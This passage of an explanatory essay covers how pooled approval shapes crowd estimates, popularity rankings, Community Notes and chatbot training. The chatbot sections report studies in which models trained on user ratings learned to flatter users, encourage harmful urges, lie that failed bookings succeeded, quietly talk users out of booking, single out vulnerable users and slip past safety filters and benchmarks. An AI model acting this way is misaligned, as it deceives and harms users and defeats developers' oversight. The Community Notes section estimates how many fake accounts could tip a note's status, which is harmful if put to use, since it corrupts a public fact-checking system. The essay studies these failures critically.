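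The students' first guesses at the number of murders averaged 838, because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which gives such guesses less influence, was 174, and the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean to judge the groups. When students could see other people's estimates, their answers converged, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident.

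The psychologist Simon Farrell objected that the information had improved individual estimates. In *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues, 2011), the researchers accepted this and explained it with an identity:

$$\text{error of the average} = \text{average individual error} - \text{diversity}$$

All three terms are averages of squared distances. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, and the identity gives 100 = 1,000 − 900. If they see each other's guesses and move to 105 and 115, their average is still 110, but the identity now gives 100 = 125 − 25. Both people are closer to the truth, but their average is no better, and an outsider who assumed the truth lay between the two guesses would now be wrong.

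A viewer may benefit from checking a popularity chart before choosing a video, even though doing so makes their choice less informative for the next viewer.

Later experiments complicated the result. Becker and Brackbill found that social influence reliably improved a crowd's estimates in decentralized networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. In a review, *The network science of collective intelligence*, Centola (2022) likewise concludes that communication helps crowds most reliably when it is less centralized. Although a popularity list gives no one person a special position, it sends everyone the same signal, which the earliest choosers help shape.

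Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that neither centralized nor equal influence is always better. When most guesses are low and a few are enormous, a group can benefit from giving one member extra influence, because that member is unlikely to have made an enormous guess and the extra weight reduces the effect of those who did. When guesses are more evenly spread, equal influence works better. The benefit of centralization probably does not carry over to a popularity count, where an honest participant adds one choice and cannot distort the total with a huge number.

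*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes giving more weight to people who change their answers less after seeing those of others, since they may know more. On a public website, however, a forger can create fake accounts that never change their answers, so this remedy for herding could give the forger extra weight. Collecting people's judgments before showing them any counts avoids that problem, but it doesn't keep fake accounts out.

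### When some popularity helps

If copying helps individuals but makes the count less informative, a moderate amount might be best. The model by Ciampaglia and colleagues contains 1,000 items, each with a fixed quality $q_i$ between 0 and 1. People choose one after another. With probability $b$, a choice follows popularity, and the item in rank $\rho_i$ gets chosen with probability

$$\frac{\rho_i^{-a}}{\sum_j \rho_j^{-a}}$$

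Otherwise, the choice depends on quality, and item $i$ is chosen with probability $q_i/\sum_j q_j$. The exponent $a$ determines how strongly attention is concentrated at the top of the list. At $a = 0$ rank makes no difference, and at $a = 1$ the tenth item gets a tenth of the first item's attention.

If all choices follow quality ($b = 0$), the average quality of the chosen items is 2/3. The average falls short of 1 because people still sometimes choose worse items, picking one of quality 0.5 half as often as one of quality 1. It drops to 1/2 if all choices follow popularity ($b = 1$), because quality then never affects what people choose.

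The table shows what happens between these extremes. The best values of $b$ come from simulations with 100 million choices each, and the other figures follow from the formula.

| Exponent $a$ | Share of popularity-based choices that go to the top item | Average quality of those choices if the ranking were perfect | Best $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.87 | about 0.3 |
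| 3 | 83% | 1.00 | 0 |

When $a$ is 0, following popularity amounts to picking at random, so it can only lower average quality. When $a$ is 3, following a perfect ranking would be excellent, but the ranking is seldom perfect because whichever item gets ahead early gets most of the popularity-based choices. People look far enough down the list to correct it, while still benefiting from its order, only when $a$ is near 1. Even then, with $b$ at 0.3, a perfect ranking would raise average quality only from 0.67 to about 0.73.

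Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate $a$ from how clicks fall with position and adjust its use of popularity accordingly. But their model assumes that everyone agrees on quality, that the items never change and that nobody fakes choices. It also uses the definition of quality discussed earlier, under which a misleading headline can count as excellent.

The favourable range also depends on how people choose. In the later model by Gaeta and colleagues, popularity affects only which items a person inspects, and the person then picks the best of them. Values of $a$ between 0 and 1 are harmful in this model because people have to inspect a very large number of items for the ranking to end up in order of quality. Above 1, inspecting a few is enough, though the best item increasingly takes the whole market. The goal also differs: the earlier model is used to maximize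 the average quality of what people choose, and the later one to find when the ranking is correct. Because of these differences, a service can't simply adopt 0.3 as the right weight for popularity.

### Counting how many people liked what they tried

As the music markets showed, a song's download count depends on how many people tried it and how many of them liked it. Ranked by downloads, a song that 200 of 1,000 listeners downloaded places above one that 50 of 100 downloaded, even though the first song may have had more listeners only because it was higher on the list.

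Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, used this distinction to propose a different ranking for the artificial music markets. They estimate a song's quality as

$$\hat{q}_i = \frac{k_i + D_i}{m + S_i}$$

where $S_i$ people have tried the song and $D_i$ of them have downloaded it. The other two numbers come from an initial test, in which $k_i$ of $m$ people downloaded the song. "Performance ranking" combines this estimate with the appeal of each title, the visibility of each position and the current download counts, and picks the order that should produce the most downloads from the next visitor.

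The researchers compared the rankings in 400 simulated markets with 50 songs each, using the model that Krumme and colleagues had fitted to the original experiments. Performance ranking produced substantially more downloads than popularity ranking. When a title's appeal was unrelated to the song's quality, it also reliably made the best song the biggest hit. When the best songs had the least appealing titles, the biggest hit varied between markets but was always one of the four best songs. Visitors could see the download counts throughout, so social influence still affected their choices.

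*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2018) studies a simpler rule that orders items by quality alone. In its model, the chance that the next purchase is item $i$ is proportional to $v_i a_i q_i$, where $v_i$ is the visibility of the item's position, $a_i$ is its appeal (which includes past purchases), and $q_i$ is its quality.

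Suppose two items have equal appeal, but one has a quality of 0.5 and the other 0.3, and first place is twice as visible as second. Score each item by multiplying its visibility by its quality. If the worse item leads a popularity list, it scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 against 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the better item, so its lead tends to grow. A quality ranking puts the better item first, where it scores 1.0 against 0.3. Each purchase of the better item adds to its appeal, so copying now favors it. Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove that under a quality ranking, the best item eventually takes the entire market with probability one.

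Both groups conclude that unpredictability comes from how a market uses social influence, not from social influence itself. Abeliuk and colleagues explain that popularity ranking uses the download count twice, to show people what is popular and to decide what they see first. Their argument is convincing for this model, but they assume that the service can estimate quality and that everyone has the same tastes. If six of ten viewers like only video A and four like only video B, A has the higher average quality and ends up with the whole market. Van Hentenryck and colleagues leave markets with different kinds of customers to later work.

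Quality ranking protects people from one kind of manipulation. A headline that gets many clicks but disappoints nearly all its readers has high appeal and low quality, so it falls in the ranking. Video C might not fall, because the anxious viewers keep watching it, and a service that measures quality by viewing time would count that as approval.

Herding distorts the estimate less than it distorts a plain count, at least where people judge for themselves after trying something, as they did with the songs. But the estimate can be easier to fake. If the leading song has an estimated quality of 0.5, a new song with 4 downloads from 20 listeners needs only 12 fake listeners who all download it to match that, since 16 ÷ 32 = 0.5. Matching the leader's total on a popular chart would take thousands. A larger initial test with trusted people would make faking harder, but it would also take longer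 to identify a good new song.

### Counting agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is designed to reward agreement between people who usually disagree. Users propose short notes to appear under misleading posts, and other users rate them as helpful or not. X shows a note publicly only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. The system began as Birdwatch in 2021, and according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), its main model now covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters and recalculates its scores every hour.

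The model predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generously this user rates compared with others. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the model infers from the ratings. Their product is positive when the user and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a note appears publicly if $i_n$ is at least 0.4 and otherwise stays hidden.

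Community Notes uses a method from personalized recommendation, as *Gaming Consensus* (2026) points out. A personalized feed uses the match between a person and an item to decide what to show that person, whereas Community Notes estimates the match to remove it from the score.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right finds note P helpful, while 70 percent of each side finds note Q helpful. A plain count puts P ahead by 80 votes to 70. Now let $f_u$ be −1 on the left and +1 on the right, let $\mu$ be 0.2, and assume that everyone is equally generous. For P, the equation gives

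$$0.2 + i_n - f_n = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0$$

so $f_n$ is −0.5 and $i_n$ is 0.3. For Q, $f_n$ is 0 and $i_n$ is 0.5. X would publish Q and hide P.

The real model also penalizes large values so that a few ratings don't have too much influence. The penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on the viewpoint numbers, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). The model therefore tends to attribute to the note itself only the support that shared viewpoints can't explain.

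This caution delays good notes. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If $\bar{r}$ is the score a note would reach with unlimited ratings of the same kind, its score after $k$ ratings is roughly

$$i_n \approx \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{k+9}$$

A note whose score is heading toward 0.6 thus needs 18 ratings to reach 0.4, and one heading toward 0.45 needs 72. By then, many people may have seen the misleading post without the note. *Needs More Ratings* calls this penalty the main barrier to publication, but also says it guards against chance and against coordinated support that takes little effort. The original designers accepted this trade-off, and *Birdwatch* (2022) prioritizes keeping bad notes hidden over publishing every good one.

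Fake votes from only one side work poorly against this system. In the example, P's score would stay at 0.3 no matter how many extra votes came from the left. In the real model, support from a like-minded rater can even lower a note's score, because it makes the note look more partisan. But five fake accounts that passed as right-leaning would be enough to publish P, since they would make up a fifth of the 25 raters on that side. Nine such accounts could hide Q by rating it unhelpful. A forger therefore needs accounts with a convincing record on the smaller side. These take more work to prepare than ordinary fake votes, but the forger might not need many.

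*Gaming Consensus* examines coordinated manipulation of this kind of system and lists defences that X adds to the basic model, such as looking for groups of accounts that rate together and collecting more ratings before settling a note's status. The example leaves out those defences and the penalties, so its numbers are a poor guide to how much effort an attack on X would take.

Requiring agreement between opponents also reduces the effect of herding within each side. If errors have a correlation of $r$ within each side and none between the sides, averaging the two sides' verdicts halves the lowest variance the crowd can reach, from $s^2r$ to $s^2r/2$. With a correlation of 0.1, a huge crowd would be as reliable as 20 independent judges instead of 10. Most of that gain disappears if both sides copy the same source.

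Another weakness is that X represents viewpoints with a single number. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X does this to avoid overfitting and expects to add dimensions as it collects more data. If that number mainly captures left and right, a note could appear to have broad agreement even if it offends a religious minority with members on both sides. Agreement between the two sides also offers no protection against a false claim that both find equally convincing.

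Community Notes ranks annotations, and its raters judge whether a note is helpful. A service that applied the same method to likes on ordinary videos would find videos that both sides enjoy, which could include videos that people watch compulsively.

### Asking people what they want

In a 2025 audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and her co-authors compared the posts that the engagement-based algorithm chose for each user with the newest posts from accounts the user followed, and asked users what they thought of both sets. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them.

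The audit is direct evidence that an engagement measure can favour content people don't want. The algorithm was personalized, but its information about each user had not corrected the error. The audit did not test a popularity list, but one that counted the same clicks and replies across all users would have no obvious way to correct the error either.

Milli and her co-authors also examined ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it might also have reinforced echo chambers, because people may ask for fewer posts from the other side as well as fewer insults. Ranking by agreement between opponents would address echo chambers better, although it might remove posts that matter a great deal to one group.

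Asking people privately largely avoids herding if they answer before seeing what others think. It can also limit forgery if the service chooses whom to ask. Suppose one account in a hundred is fake. If anyone can vote, those accounts could cast most of the votes on a little-known video, but in a random sample of 400 viewers, about four would be fake. A forger could still flood one video's audience with fake viewers, so the service would need to draw its sample from established accounts. A sample of 400 also has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is too large to tell many closely matched items apart.

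The answers depend on when the service asks. One of the anxious viewers might want another health video at two in the morning and wish the next day that the service had stopped showing those videos. Asking later would reveal that regret but not a successful deception, because someone who still believes a false health claim may sincerely say that the video was worth watching.

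## AI systems trained on the approval of many users

Chatbots usually have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside their answers, and some developers train their systems on the results. In this form of pooled approval, a developer combines many people's judgments into one score and adjusts the system to raise it. This resembles popularity ranking because everyone's votes shape one shared system rather than a separate system for each person.

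### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and after that on people's judgments of its own answers. Typically, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will approve of an answer. If $x$ is the request and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the standard formula is the one Arena uses to rank whole models, on a different scale:

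$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

If 73 percent of raters prefer one answer to another, their scores differ by about 1.

Users of a live service seldom compare two answers, so some methods skip the comparisons and train directly on thumbs up and down. With a reward model, the developer adjusts the language model to write higher-scoring answers without straying too far from how it wrote before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this adjustment:

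$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the original model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, $\beta$ sets how hard the developer pushes for approval, and $Z(x)$ makes the new chances add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 20 percent of the time and otherwise corrects it. If agreeing answers score 1 point higher and $\beta$ is 1, training raises the share of agreeing answers to 40 percent.

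### Pooled ratings, individual answers

Unlike a popularity count, the reward $r(x,y)$ depends on information about the user, because $x$ includes everything they have written in the conversation and any notes the service adds about them. The trained model can therefore answer each user differently, even though the ratings are pooled.

Training a chatbot on the pooled approval of many users does not protect people the way showing everyone the same list does, because the chatbot can learn to answer different kinds of messages differently. Suppose 100 people ask it about a headache. Ninety-eight write calmly and approve of a reassuring answer, while two write in a panic and approve only of an alarming one. If everyone had to get the same answer, the alarming one would lose by 98 votes to 2. But it wins 2 to 0 among the panicked messages, so with enough such examples the chatbot learns to alarm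 anyone who writes that way, even without a record of any individual.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model generally knows nothing about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, the model has already seen messages from the person who will judge it, so it can learn to adapt its tricks to that person.

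### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to exploit this in four kinds of task. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the new version.

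| Task | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Say that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
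| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

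All the simulated users in the first tests rewarded harmful answers. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice, so the researchers ran the therapy task again and made only some of the users vulnerable. Notes at the start of each conversation described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful urges, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone checking 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones.

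In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them without being given that information. It did so from their messages alone, or from their favourite colour when that was the only difference in its stored notes about users. In another test, vulnerable users and others opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with others. Deleting a chatbot's stored notes about its users would therefore not be enough to prevent targeting.

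### Remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task. But they improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. The tests were also poor at detecting the original problem, since the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same as it had before training.

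The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter was consistently best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is harder to recognize as manipulation, and the filter often missed it.

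The researchers also had trained models write out their reasoning before answering. The models almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user, although the training had not included any written reasoning. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. But the result suggests that a developer could not rely on written reasoning to reveal the problem.

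The main limitation is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues did not use real people because of the cost and the ethical problems, and they acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that kept failing. They argue that the 2 percent result still matters because only a small minority of real users would have to reward harmful answers.

That is a good answer to doubts about how many people are vulnerable, but real feedback is also much sparser than in the experiment. Users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to only about one answer in a thousand. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable and they react as often as everyone else, their hearts appear on two answers in 100,000. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would still collect 2,000 such hearts a day. The experiment does not show whether a model could learn to target people from such sparse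 and inconsistent data.

### Tests with real feedback

Meta has trained a chatbot on the hearts that users give its answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from a million examples and used it alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million requests for each version. Users gave hearts to 0.128 percent of answers from the version that gave hearts the most weight, compared with 0.100 percent from the version that gave them no weight, an increase of 28 percent.

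That version was also more cheerful, but its helpfulness score was 16 percent lower, and it scored worse on safety too. It also began to say goodbye more often, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and it sometimes repeated its goodbyes to people who were still talking. A version that gave hearts a third as much weight received 9.7 percent more hearts, and its helpfulness score was about 4 percent lower.

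Training on real approval can therefore teach a model to exploit the measure, though saying goodbye too often is fairly harmless. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be more emotionally dependent on the answers. Han and colleagues did not report whether the model treated vulnerable people differently.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more serious harm in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude validated what the user already believed. In some of these, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or had a divine identity.

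The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions got thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regret at sending a message Claude had written. But when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, ratings were again above average. Thumbs ratings can therefore help detect some harm that people regret, but they also reward successful deception.

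Paid raters and written principles may not fully solve this. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave harmful ones higher scores. They tested it on 360 artificial requests designed to invite harmful answers.

Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated better answers. Sharma and colleagues also did not train a model on the ratings. Their study supports the assumption that some real users reward harmful answers, but neither it nor the Meta experiment tested whether a model trained on real feedback learns to single those users out.

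### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company released the update on April 24 and 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably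 amplified the problem.

This is the company's early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, so it does not establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. The episode is clearer evidence that users' approval can fail as a test of safety. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' response.

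The update also shows that a habit learned from all users can affect individual users differently. OpenAI says that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. If a model learns simply to agree, it will encourage an angry person's anger and a frightened person's fears. The model in the simulated therapy task learned which users were vulnerable, but an agreeable model doesn't have to, because users' messages already express the weaknesses it will reinforce.

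### Does approval training cause flattery?

Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system agrees with or flatters users who need correction. The usual explanation is that people reward agreement and training amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that this amplification occurs when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highest.

In the earlier example, agreement with a false belief rose from 20 to 40 percent because agreeing answers scored 1 point higher. If correcting answers scored 1 point higher instead, agreement would fall from 20 to 8 percent. The result also depends on how often the model agreed at the start. If it agreed only 1 percent of the time, the same reward for agreement would raise that rate to 2.7 percent.

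Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on requests in which users suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the requests, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than answers that didn't. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those requests and less common on the rest. Training on approval can therefore make a model more or less likely to agree with users' wrong answers, depending on what raters reward in each kind of conversation.

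The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when people rate answers to their own requests, because someone with a misconception may prefer an answer that shares it. Users who give a thumbs up or down on a live service are rating answers to their own requests.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, looked for a preference for agreement in three collections of human ratings. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable.

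| Ratings | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where the user was right, but it varied a good deal with the source of the ratings. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge may matter more than how many there are.

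Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily reduce inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges that followed written criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony called for rewarding answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was wrong. Models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models rewarded for the opposite values. The researchers chose 20 values likely to cause inappropriate agreement, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

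Other evidence suggests that much of the flattery comes from earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three ways in three families of open models after each training stage. In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score just before preference training was at least 92 percent of the score just after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These were small research models, and a company's training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have a different effect.

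Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models and found that the models already tended to go along with a claim in the question before any fine-tuning. Even at that stage, a claim from a professor influenced them more than one from an unreliable source. When a user objected without giving a reason, the models largely kept their answers before fine-tuning, but every later version changed its answers more often. The later training included supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the finding does not show that training on approval alone caused the change.

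Training on approval may also make a model's answers less accurate by making it warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates that training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when users also stated a belief. A similar loss of accuracy is plausible in Meta's model trained on heart reactions, because the model became more cheerful and its reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

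Approval training does not seem to be the original source of most flattery, but it can amplify a tendency a model already has. This fits OpenAI's account, in which thumbs-up and thumbs-down data weakened a signal that had been restraining the model.

### Memory and user profiles

A chatbot that remembers its users has more of their views to agree with. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes made flattery worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Later tests suggest the effect is fairly broad.

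Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that called for correction or qualification, each written to suit an invented user. Adding a paragraph about that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the added text alone does not explain the increase. The effect was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

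The way a service stores memories also matters. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer simulated conversations in which users expressed a misconception. They then asked models a question that a model would get wrong if it accepted the misconception. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without this context.

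| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from the memory system Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from the memory system Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes did more harm than the full conversation, probably because they kept the user's claim and left out the chatbot's correction. In a further test, when users admitted their mistake after the chatbot corrected them, Mem0's error rate on moral questions fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent. Storing the chatbot's side of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange also substantially reduced the problem. When users had been right, the notes helped models correct their own mistakes, so removing the notes would reduce flattery but also sacrifice some accuracy.

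When an agent writes its own notes, agreeing with a user once can affect later chats. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes agents that accept a user's claim, write it down, and rely on it when the original conversation is no longer visible. *PersistBench* (2026) finds that stored notes can also lead models to flatter a user's identity or defer to their claimed expertise.

All these tests used artificial users or conversations, so they show that memory can increase flattery but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

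### What developers have changed

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' ratings looked good, and to giving more weight to its testers' impressions. OpenAI did not promise in either of its accounts to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and announced more personalization, including a choice of default personalities. That choice could help people who want blunter answers, but it could also let people who enjoy flattery get more of it.

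Sharma and colleagues report that developers now often supplement human feedback with training examples generated from written principles, though human feedback remains central. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that, without a profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. Developers can evidently make this behaviour rare, at least on a test of this kind.

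Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 point would keep agreement at 20 percent. The developer would need a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, and the researchers have not tested their version in practice. The penalty would also not help the simulated therapy users, whose problem was a harmful urge rather than a false belief.

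Measuring long-term satisfaction misses people who are still deceived, and so does asking people later whether a video was worth watching. In the Claude conversations where users had acted on false beliefs, most still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

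## What one approval score does to people who disagree

A developer can lose information by pooling approval even when the answers do not flatter or deceive anyone. If users disagree about which answer is better, a single score produces one ranking for all of them, and votes do not record how much each person cares.

### Sixty mild preferences and forty strong ones

Suppose 100 users compare two answers to the same request. Sixty slightly prefer answer A, valuing it at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5. The other forty strongly prefer B, valuing it at 1.0 and A at 0.1. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins by 60 to 40, even though B has the higher average value, or utility. A's average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, while B's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.70.

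Collecting more votes would not help. If the sixty cared a lot and the forty hardly at all, the count would still be 60 to 40, but A would then be the better choice. No method of counting can tell these two populations apart if people always vote for the answer they prefer.

Real people are less consistent, and this provides some of the missing information. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B, while someone who strongly prefers B will almost never pick A. The formula that reward models use for comparisons can describe this if each person $u$ has their own utilities $U_u$:

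$$P(u \text{ picks } y \text{ over } y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(U_u(y)-U_u(y'))}}$$

Here $\beta$ is how reliably people's choices follow their utilities, not the training strength as in the last section. When $\beta$ is 5, the sixty pick A only 62 percent of the time and the forty pick B 99 percent of the time, so B wins by about 62 votes to 38. A wins only when $\beta$ is above about 16, at which point people pick the option they prefer five times out of six even if its utility is only 0.1 higher.

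### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss by a ratio they call distortion:

$$\text{distortion}=\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility obtained}}$$

With consistent voters, the example has a distortion of 0.70 ÷ 0.40 = 1.75. A training method's distortion is the worst ratio it can produce in any population, and a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

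Their analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses according to the formula above with the same $\beta$, and that the developer has as many comparisons as it wants. If each user supplies only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

| $\beta$ | How often people pick the better answer when the gap is 0.1 | When the gap is 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
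|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 5.00 |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | 10.00 |

The proof uses an example in which comparison data doesn't reveal a minority's strong preference. Suppose $\beta$ is 5 and there are many possible answers. Twenty users in a hundred get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest. The other eighty get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the rest. The minority almost always votes for the special answer, while the majority votes against it only somewhat more often than not, so every comparison between two answers comes out at about 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08, but the developer can do no better than guess which one it is.

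How close a method comes to this limit depends on how it uses the comparisons. In this analysis, the usual method with a reward model has the same distortion as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the comparisons. Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. The table gives Gölz and colleagues' results for large $\beta$.

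| Method | Model free to change | Model kept close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model or DPO | Between about $\beta$ and a multiple of $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee in both settings. But it would not help the forty users in the first example, because with only two answers and consistent voters it also picks A.

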